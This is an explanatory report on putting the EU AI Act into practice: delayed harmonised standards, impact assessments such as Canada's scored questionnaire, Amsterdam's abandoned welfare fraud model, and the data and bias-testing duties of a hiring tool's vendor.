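In step 5, the Commission checks the text against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible so that anyone can verify the result objectively. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Every entry in the weak column of the hiring table would fail these criteria.

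In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

By then the work was already late, as CEN and CENELEC had missed the first request's deadline of 30 April 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted emergency measures, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

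The deadline may have been as much to blame as the committee. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) puts the average time for setting a European standard at six years, which the Commission now wants to cut to four. The Commission had allowed less than two years for the AI standards, and the experts had few older standards to copy.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee's work, reported that the delay had affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available. Legislators preferred fixed dates, so companies may have to meet some of the duties without a standard. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it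 had no plans for common specifications and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The first standard to arrive

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems. A quality management system is the set of rules, records and responsibilities a company uses to try to make sure its work is done correctly. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). This was a little over three years after the first request, which is later than the Commission had scheduled but faster than the European average.

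*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the October 2025 draft turns Article 17 of the Act into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can put in place and an auditor can examine. The Commission had already rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because it differs from the Act on what counts as a risk and on what the management system is for.

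If the invented vendor follows EN 18286, its quality management system is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act. This is a smaller change than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in stating that "This standard changes everything". The vendor gets no presumption that its training data are representative or that its tool is accurate, because other articles of the Act deal with those and need standards of their own. A standard on company management is also unlikely to settle whether 80% is an appropriate threshold for a hiring tool.

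Europe's first harmonised standard for AI is almost entirely about process. Process was probably the easiest place to start, because companies have run quality management systems for decades, while experts still disagree about how to measure fairness. The first of the two imagined vendors, with its excellent records and its score of 64%, could well meet the standard.

### Who is in the room

If standards define the law's vague terms, it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that outsiders could find neither minutes of the meetings nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reproduces the question in which the group made this complaint. The group believes that large technology companies dominate the standards committee, JTC 21, and wants consultants on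 the committee to disclose their clients. It took its complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025.

The group's legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts both rulings but applies them only after a standard appears in the Official Journal. By that reasoning, the public has been entitled to see EN 18286 since October 2026, but drafts, minutes and agendas can stay closed. However, the experts decide what "sufficiently representative" will mean during drafting, before the public has a right to see the text.

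In response to concerns about industry dominance, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak reassurance, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. The Commission also argued that industry has to play a central part because the work is highly technical and companies will be the main users. That is a reasonable argument for including companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

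Other interests have some representation. An association for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. The EU also funds some of this participation through grants that cover all fields of standardisation, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But Anjinho also made several suggestions for greater openness, which her office published two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards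 for AI* (2026). She cannot force the Commission to follow these suggestions, and the Commission can only press CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations with their own confidentiality rules.

### Are principles too vague to guide anyone?

Some critics doubt that principles have any effect at all. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and they have a long professional tradition, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers have little of this. On this view, better wording would not be enough, because there is no established profession to interpret it. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) more bluntly calls the principles meaningless, isolated from the places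 where people build and learn about AI, and toothless.

Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, suspects that the vagueness was deliberate. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he recounts how the group began with a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Pressure from other members reduced these to "critical concerns".

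A comparison of five texts by Ronanki and colleagues, including the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, gives the complaint some support. Of the 22 principles they looked for, only accountability, security and transparency had a clear definition and recommendations in all five texts. Accuracy appeared only in the proposed Act.

Defenders of principles reply that vagueness makes agreement possible. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observed that people can commit themselves to an abstract ideal such as equality while disagreeing about what it requires, which lets them cooperate and work out the details later. Dozens of governments would not have signed an OECD text that contained the 80% threshold. In the defenders' view, legislators, standards committees and engineers can make the principles specific later.

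Metzinger's two red lines, on social scoring and autonomous weapons, are a fair test of that reply, and the results are mixed. The AI Act bans social scoring, so one vague concern became law within five years. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems. Fairness falls in between, because the Act turned it mostly into duties about data. Neither the Act nor the first harmonised standard puts a figure on "sufficiently representative", so much of the vagueness is left for vendors to resolve.

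In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading principles changes developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, and compared them with a control group. They found no effect. The scenarios were hypothetical and the code concerns computing in general, so the study cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one in a company that disciplines people for breaking its code. Still, the result gives organisations reason to doubt that circulating a document is enough to change what developers do.

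It weakens the defenders' reply less, because that reply never depended on developers being influenced by a list of values. The reply does need evidence that the later, more specific links change behaviour, and there is a little. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd (2021) gave engineers a problematic dataset and gave some of them a datasheet describing where the data came from and what was wrong with it. Those with the datasheet were more likely to notice the ethical problems. The study was small, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it.

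*Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which about 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's performance in mathematics. Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data, and engineers who received better data also worked harder. If the same holds for hiring, the invented firm should spend money on its data before spending any on a code of ethics, and a requirement that names the data to fix will help group B more than one that tells the developers to be fair.

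## Deciding whether to build or buy the system at all

Before the invented firm spends anything on data, it has to decide whether it wants a ranking model at all. Changing its mind now would waste only a few meetings, while doing so two years later would waste the money spent on the project, and by then several people's careers may depend on it going ahead.

Guidance for this stage mostly covers four tasks: state the problem, compare the proposed system with the current way of working and with simpler tools, consult the people the system would affect, and write down in advance the conditions for stopping the project.

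### The problem and the alternatives

A firm that says "We need AI to rank our applicants" has named something to buy without stating its problem. The problem is that its recruiters read only 500 of 10,000 applications, so they may never read one from a well-qualified person. Suppose they currently read applications in order of arrival, which penalises anyone who applies late.

Stated like that, the problem has several possible solutions. The firm could hire a recruiter to read all 10,000 applications, which at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or roughly half a working year. It could use a plain rule to remove applicants who lack a licence that the job legally requires. It could also read 500 applications at random. About 40% of the applicants in the firm's test sample were qualified, so a random 500 would contain about 200 qualified people. A model has to beat that figure by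 enough to justify the cost of buying, testing and supervising it.

Canadian federal departments must state in writing why they are automating and what performance they expect, and must consult their lawyers while the project is still a concept, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

Consulting the people affected is most useful while the team can still decide against the system. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of them. If a team commits to a system first and offers safeguards afterwards, those safeguards may not address the objections people actually have.

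The firm's stopping rules might be these:

- Stop if the tool's top 500 contains fewer than 300 qualified people.
- Stop if qualified applicants from one group are still less than 80% as likely to reach the top 500 as those from the other, after one attempt to fix the tool.
- Stop if the tool would cost more each year than paying someone to read everything.
- Stop if applicants' representatives object to the ranking itself and the head of recruitment cannot answer them in writing.

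Each rule needs a date and the name of the person who will apply it. The words "after one attempt" matter because a team can nearly always think of another adjustment to try.

### Three kinds of impact assessment

Organisations usually record these decisions in an impact assessment, but the three best-known models differ a good deal in how well they suit this purpose. They are the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU AI Act, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard with guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals and society. The table describes Article 27 as adopted in 2024.

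| | AI Act, Article 27 | Canada | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems | Federal departments whose systems make or support decisions about clients | Any organisation that chooses to |
| When | Before first use | At the start of design, again before launch, then on a schedule | At times the organisation sets, with repeats when the system or its use changes |
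| What it contains | How and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could harm and how, human oversight, and plans for complaints and failures | 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, with a score | The system, its data and model, its setting, the people affected, benefits, harms, failures and misuse |
| Who sees it | The supervising authority; public bodies also put a summary in an EU database | Anyone, on a government website | Whoever the organisation shows it to |

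Under Article 27, the deployer assesses a high-risk system after it is finished, which is too late to help much with the decision to build it. The deployer must notify the authority of the results but does not need its approval. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 does not require this.

The hypothetical firm is not required to do this assessment, so it could use the ISO standard instead and start before it has chosen a vendor. The standard lets the organisation decide which uses are too sensitive for normal approval, so a firm can leave stopping rules out of its process, and outsiders need not find out whether it included them.

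### How Canada scores a project

Canada's questionnaire is the only one of the three that produces a numerical score. A project can score up to 169 points for risk, of which 55 concern data and 52 concern the impact on people. The score as a percentage of 169 determines the project's level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

The department can also collect up to 77 points for mitigation, meaning the steps it has taken to reduce the risks. If it earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from its raw risk score. Here are two imaginary projects that both qualify for the deduction:

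| Risk points | Raw score | Score after the deduction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 58% | 49% | II |
| 102 | 60% | 51% | III |

Both were at Level III before the deduction. Four points out of 169 now put them in different levels, although no one can credibly claim to measure an AI system's risk that precisely.

The mitigation score also has a cutoff. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to move the project in the top row down to Level II. With one point fewer, the project stays at Level III with its full 58%.

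The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lets a Level II system make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human has to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official has to approve the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, but under the 2023 rules, one mitigation point could determine whether a system needed that human decision and senior approval.

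Any threshold produces near misses, including the firm's own 80%. The larger problem with a scored questionnaire is that the team that wants the project to go ahead fills in the form and can see how many points each answer is worth. The Canadian scoring makes this worse in two ways. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on the risk questions, not knowing makes a system look safer. Consultation is also worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a team could score nothing for it and still get the deduction.

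The scoring does improve on an unstructured assessment, because every department has to answer the same questions and the level sets duties that the team cannot negotiate. A sensible department with a score of 49% would adopt the Level III safeguards anyway, although the form gives it no reason to.

### Does anyone read them?

Publishing the assessments is supposed to discourage generous scoring, because outsiders can check the answers. Scassa, a Canadian law professor, writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that departments are meant to put their assessments on the government's open data portal, but suggests that only some of the assessments are there.

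Published impact assessments vary in how informative they are. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised a completed assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews because it began with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to explain the answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), also proposed that the outside experts who review a system review its impact assessment. That would address the problem of teams assessing their own work, at least for projects that need a review. Level I projects have not needed one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps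 prioritise benefit claims put it at Level I, which meant no peer review and no public notice.

Even a full assessment may miss what matters to the people concerned. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the published assessment of Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The government's documents emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards. Applicants were trying to work out from one another's cases how officials had reached their decisions, and long, uncertain waits were among the main harms they suffered. The assessment did not adequately capture this harm. Applicants who post on Reddit are probably unhappier than most, but the department could still have learned about the waiting by asking applicants.

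A public list of systems has similar limits. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. It found that the register describes the technology but has little information about the discretion and training of the staff who use it, or how they handle uncertain results. The paper objects that citizens can learn that a system exists without gaining any way to contest what it does.

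### Less help with planning than with testing

Organisations outside government can choose from many voluntary tools, but few of the available certificates deal with the decision to build. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined the 938 entries in the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI as of 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for systems or organisations that meet set criteria.

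The trust marks most often covered testing and monitoring, and far less often planning and design or data collection. Transparency was the most common aim across the whole catalogue, followed by fairness and robustness, while few tools dealt with environmental effects. Training materials were the least common type of tool. The marks were mostly for developers, data scientists and business leaders, and seldom for the public bodies that might want to check their work.

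Papademas and colleagues conclude that the field treats trustworthiness as something to inspect at the end, when a flaw in the data or the purpose may be too expensive to fix. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they used the OECD's labels without reclassifying the entries, and the catalogue includes only entries that met the OECD's criteria. They counted only 24 marks, and the count cannot establish how many companies use the marks or whether they work. Some of the imbalance is also natural, because a certifier needs something to certify. Still, a firm that relies on a trust mark will probably get little help in deciding whether to build or buy a system at all.

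### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed nearly all the advice available and still abandoned its welfare fraud model. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses the figures.

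When the city started the project in 2019, caseworkers looked through each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' first look, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

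Officials also knew that a national algorithm for spotting fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city built in many safeguards. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of whom approved. The model's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights, among others. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make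 the decision. The city also wrote work instructions meant to keep staff from trusting the model too much, and trained them to use its results.

The city also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought that processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. In response, the team removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

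### The bias tests and the pilot

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In 2022, they ran it on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

The system was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers and found that they, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

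The team then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave those from non-Western nationals less weight and those from Western nationals more. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city missed this because it had not tested for differences by parenthood.

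In spring and summer 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

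Part of the excess probably arose because the score that triggered a flag was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model had flagged 14% of the 1,600, twice the caseworkers' rate, and been wrong about half of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 110 people. If equal numbers of women and men had applied, a split of 60 women to 50 men would look like a 20% gap, and chance alone could easily produce that.

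The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers. If so, the pilot had no direct comparison with the old method and could not have settled the question it was meant to answer.

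In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. The team wanted about another year of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

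### Did the guidelines work?

One reading is that they worked, because the city made preventing discrimination a condition of continuing, measured whether the model met that condition, and stopped when it could not tell. The pilot involved 1,600 applications rather than years of them. Rotterdam, by contrast, told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and suspended the model only after journalists had investigated it.

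On the opposite reading, the project should never have reached real applicants. The Participation Council had advised against it 20 months before the project ended. The city changed the list of variables in response but went ahead anyway, and the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. De Zwart thinks the city used every tool the field recommends on an idea that was wrong from the beginning. In his view, adjusting the weights for nationality could still leave migrant women worse off, and nobody can check every such combination of characteristics.

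Some people who worked on Smart Check object to its ending for a different reason. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. If the city wanted to treat applicants more fairly, ending the project did not help.

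The first reading is right about the tests, and the second is right about the decision to start. The tests produced bad results and somebody acted on them, which most organisations can't claim to have done. But the condition that ended the project was a poor stopping rule, because no pilot of any size can rule out discrimination "with certainty". A maximum gap between groups, a minimum number of cases and a limit on the number of repairs would have given the team a fair chance of passing and a clear point at which to give up. These criteria would not have answered the Participation Council's main objection, which was to using the data in this way at all.

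De Zwart has asked why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Somebody would have had to ask that question in 2019, when the city was choosing which problem to solve, because no bias test on Smart Check could have prompted it.

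## Collecting and checking the data

Suppose the invented firm orders a ranking model from the vendor. The vendor holds 50,000 applications sent to its earlier customers, including 10,000 from people in group B, and plans to train the model on them.

Article 10 of the AI Act sets data requirements for providers of high-risk systems. It covers training data, from which the model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune the model; and testing data, which they keep apart for an independent check before release. The requirements apply to hiring tools from December 2027. Providers can hardly put off the work until then, because a tool they want to sell in 2028 will probably learn from data they already have.

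### Origin and fitness for purpose

The provider has to know where its data came from and, if they are personal, why somebody originally collected them. This comes first because a vendor cannot use even perfect data without the right to do so. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, an organisation needs a legal ground for processing personal data and cannot freely reuse them for another purpose. The 50,000 applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, and training a commercial product is a different purpose. The vendor's lawyers will have to check each customer separately, since applicants to different companies will have read different privacy notices.

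Next the vendor has to assess whether the data suit the job. Article 10 gives little practical detail on this. But for *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's technical requirements into 488 questions for makers of hiring tools. Some cover mundane details, such as which languages the tool supports, who checked the translations, and how the software extracts facts from a PDF CV.

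The mundane questions matter. For example, if the vendor's software drops the right-hand column of two-column CVs, the model will learn from CVs with half the applicants' experience missing. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested whether teams that answer the questions build better tools. A small vendor may also give up long before reaching question 488.

The data must also reflect the setting in which customers will use the system, including its geography. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) warns that a model is unlikely to work well if that setting does not match its training data. For example, even a large set of job applications to Dutch banks is a poor guide to hiring nurses in Portugal.

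### Why "was hired before" is a poor label

Each training example needs a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. Article 10 requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The vendor wants to predict who would do the job well, but it only has a record of whom earlier recruiters hired.

Suppose that 40% of each group in the vendor's data were qualified, or 16,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B. Recruiters hired 1,600 of the qualified people from group A (10%) and 240 from group B (6%). A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give a qualified applicant from group B 60% of the chance of an equally qualified applicant from group A. It would have learned the recruiters' preferences, since the two groups don't differ in ability in this example.

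An ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem if the testing data used the same label, because the model would score better the more closely it copied the old recruiters. Another 10,000 applications with that label would not help either, since they would only teach the model the same preference more precisely. The label also marks all 18,160 qualified people whom the recruiters turned down as failures, although nobody knows how they would have performed.

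The model can also make this problem worse. Once recruiters hire from the top of its list, next year's labels will partly record the model's choices. Article 10 requires providers to look especially for bias that arises when a system's output influences its later input.

The alternatives have faults too. Managers' ratings exist only for the 1,840 people who got jobs, and managers have their own biases. Whether someone stayed for two years depends partly on how the company treated them. The vendor could pay two people to judge applications blind, as in the firm's own test, but if each spent five minutes on every application, 6,000 applications would take 1,000 hours in total. Punzi and colleagues suggest asking how the provider chose these readers and whether they bring a variety of perspectives. If the vendor hires the recruiters who made the original decisions, they may reproduce the old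 labels.

### How a removed attribute comes back

Deleting the column that records each applicant's group, as developers often suggest, can fail to solve this problem. Boyd (2020) explains why in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, using parole as the example. If a parole board has a history of racial discrimination, race helps to predict its decisions, and so does anything that correlates with race, such as a postcode.

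In the hiring case, suppose that 600 of the firm's 6,000 applicants from group A and 2,800 of its 4,000 applicants from group B live in the north of the city. Group B then makes up about 82% of northern applicants and 18% of the rest. If the vendor's past data have a similar pattern, a model trained on old hiring decisions will associate a northern postcode with rejection and mark northern applicants down, even though it has no data on anyone's group. It will also mark down the 600 applicants from group A who live there.

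The vendor can also delete postcodes, but schools, sports clubs and career breaks may carry much of the same information. Amsterdam left nationality out of its welfare model and tried to avoid proxies for it, but the model still wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often. Deleting every field that correlates with group membership would leave very little to rank people by. Some proxies are also real qualifications. Years of experience, for instance, correlate with age and time spent caring for children, but they matter in many jobs.

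A better approach is to measure how much each field contributes. Punzi and colleagues mention ablation tests, in which developers remove one attribute from the CVs and see how the scores change. The vendor can also try to predict each applicant's group from the remaining fields. If the prediction succeeds, those fields still contain proxies. The techniques that Singer, Brecker and Sunyaev (2024) collected from 39 articles in *From Guidelines to Practice* include a check that predicts sensitive attributes. But the vendor can only run this check if it knows the true group of at least some applicants.

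### Who is missing

Under Article 10, data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom customers will use the system and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor should count people in the combinations the tool will encounter, such as group by type of job, because a large total for a group can include very few applicants for some jobs. If only 60 of 10,000 applications from group B were for engineering jobs, the model has learned very little about engineers from group B.

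Article 10 also requires the provider to identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The vendor could buy more engineering applications, since data sets that fall short individually may meet the standard together. It could also give the 60 more weight, or generate artificial applications that resemble them. Singer and colleagues note that altering a dataset to reduce bias can make the model perform worse. Artificial applications based on 60 real ones will also share whatever was unusual about those 60. Closing one gap can also widen another, as happened when Amsterdam reweighted its data.

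The remaining option is to sell the tool for office jobs only. Sales departments will dislike this, but it needs no new data and avoids using 60 applications to represent every engineer in group B.

### What goes into a datasheet

Article 10 prescribes no particular form for recording all this. The best-known one is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* by analogy with the technical sheets that accompany electronic components. It has 57 questions, by the count in *CroissantMiner* (2026). These are the kinds of entry that would help a buyer of the invented tool:

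| Part of the datasheet | Possible entry for the hiring data |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Seven companies collected these applications to fill vacancies. Our lawyers approved their use for training on the dates below. |
| Composition | 10,000 of 50,000 applications are from group B, but only 60 of those are for engineering jobs. |
| Collection | Online applications only. Two of the companies also accepted paper ones, which we do not have. |
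| Preparation and labelling | Two readers judged 6,000 applications and disagreed about 11% of them. We filled in 2,300 missing end dates with the average length of a job. |
| Uses | Do not use for engineering jobs. |
| Distribution and maintenance | We do not share the data. The head of data reviews them every March. |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording why a team filled in missing values instead of deleting the rows, and what the filled cells now mean, so that the next user does not have to work this out. When a team fills in missing job end dates, for example, a person who left a job after a month to look after a parent might appear to have stayed for three years.

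### Do datasheets help?

In a small experiment, Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers 171 photographs and a plan for a jewellery chain to use facial recognition to detect repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Boyd had chosen the photographs so that 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven of the engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked out what to do. Those with the datasheet were more likely to notice ethical problems, and noticed them earlier.

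However, that datasheet included an explicit warning that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male. The experiment is therefore good evidence that engineers notice written warnings, but weaker evidence about datasheets in general.

Real documentation often has no such warning. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data, in March 2023. Only 7,433 of them (31%) had a dataset card, the platform's version of a datasheet, with anything written on it. Popular datasets were better documented. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those nobody had downloaded.

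But even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the general description. Yang and colleagues identified sections by exact title, so they will have missed warnings under other headings. The figures are also more than three years old. Still, *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found a similar pattern in another collection, where data cards covered technical details fairly thoroughly but included little about privacy, legal and ethical matters, or limitations.

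So authors most often neglect the part that probably helped Boyd's engineers, probably in part because they gain little by writing it. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research that found a lack of organisational incentives for such documents, and a vendor that lists its data's faults gives competitors information they can use to win its customers. The hiring firm could create an incentive by refusing to buy a tool without a completed entry on uses and limitations.

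### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

Checking whether the tool treats qualified people from both groups alike requires knowing who belongs to which group. This is legally fairly simple for sex and age, which the GDPR treats as ordinary personal data. Ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership belong to its "special categories", which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. A firm that never asks applicants about their ethnicity, in order to protect their privacy, therefore cannot measure whether its tool discriminates by ethnicity.

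Job applicants may feel that they cannot safely refuse when a hiring company asks for their consent. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, considers consent unlikely to be free when one side has much more power. They conclude that a hiring company generally cannot rely on consent.

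The original AI Act had a narrow exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act has almost the same six safeguards twice, struck out in the old place and added in the new one:

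- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the check.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data technically and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
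- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not do.

The new users may look only for bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare for their duties under Article 10.

The hiring firm can now check its own applicants' results by ethnicity, which the old exception did not allow. But no other party may see the applicants' names and ethnicities, so the firm would have to run the analysis itself and send the vendor only the totals. It is less clear whether the vendor may run such checks itself after release. He and colleagues read the old exception as covering only development, and the vendor's permission in Article 4a still refers to the same checks on data sets.

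### For and against the extension

The European Parliament and Council argued that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk list can do serious harm, such as a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that under the old rule, the provider of a system that was not high-risk had to either give up checking sensitive attributes or argue that its own product was high-risk. Few companies would choose the second option, because it would subject them to the Act's heaviest duties.

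The data protection authorities were more cautious. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the extension in principle. They accepted that undetected bias could harm more people than the check would put at risk. But they feared abuse, and wanted the permission to cover systems that are not high-risk only where the possible harm was serious enough. They also objected that the Commission's proposal weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

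Legislators restored the "strictly necessary" requirement but did not add a separate test of how serious the harm must be. A company also needs no approval under Article 4a before it starts. A business with 20 employees could therefore decide for itself that it needs a list of its applicants' religions and illnesses, and a thief could steal that list.

Other objections concern how much good the permission will do. Article 4a does not require its new users to look for bias, so a deployer that suspects it would dislike the result can choose not to check. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the safeguards assume an organisation will use sensitive data briefly and then delete them, whereas AI agents need continual checks. A firm whose vendor retrains its hiring tool every year has a milder version of this problem, since it may have to collect the data again each time.

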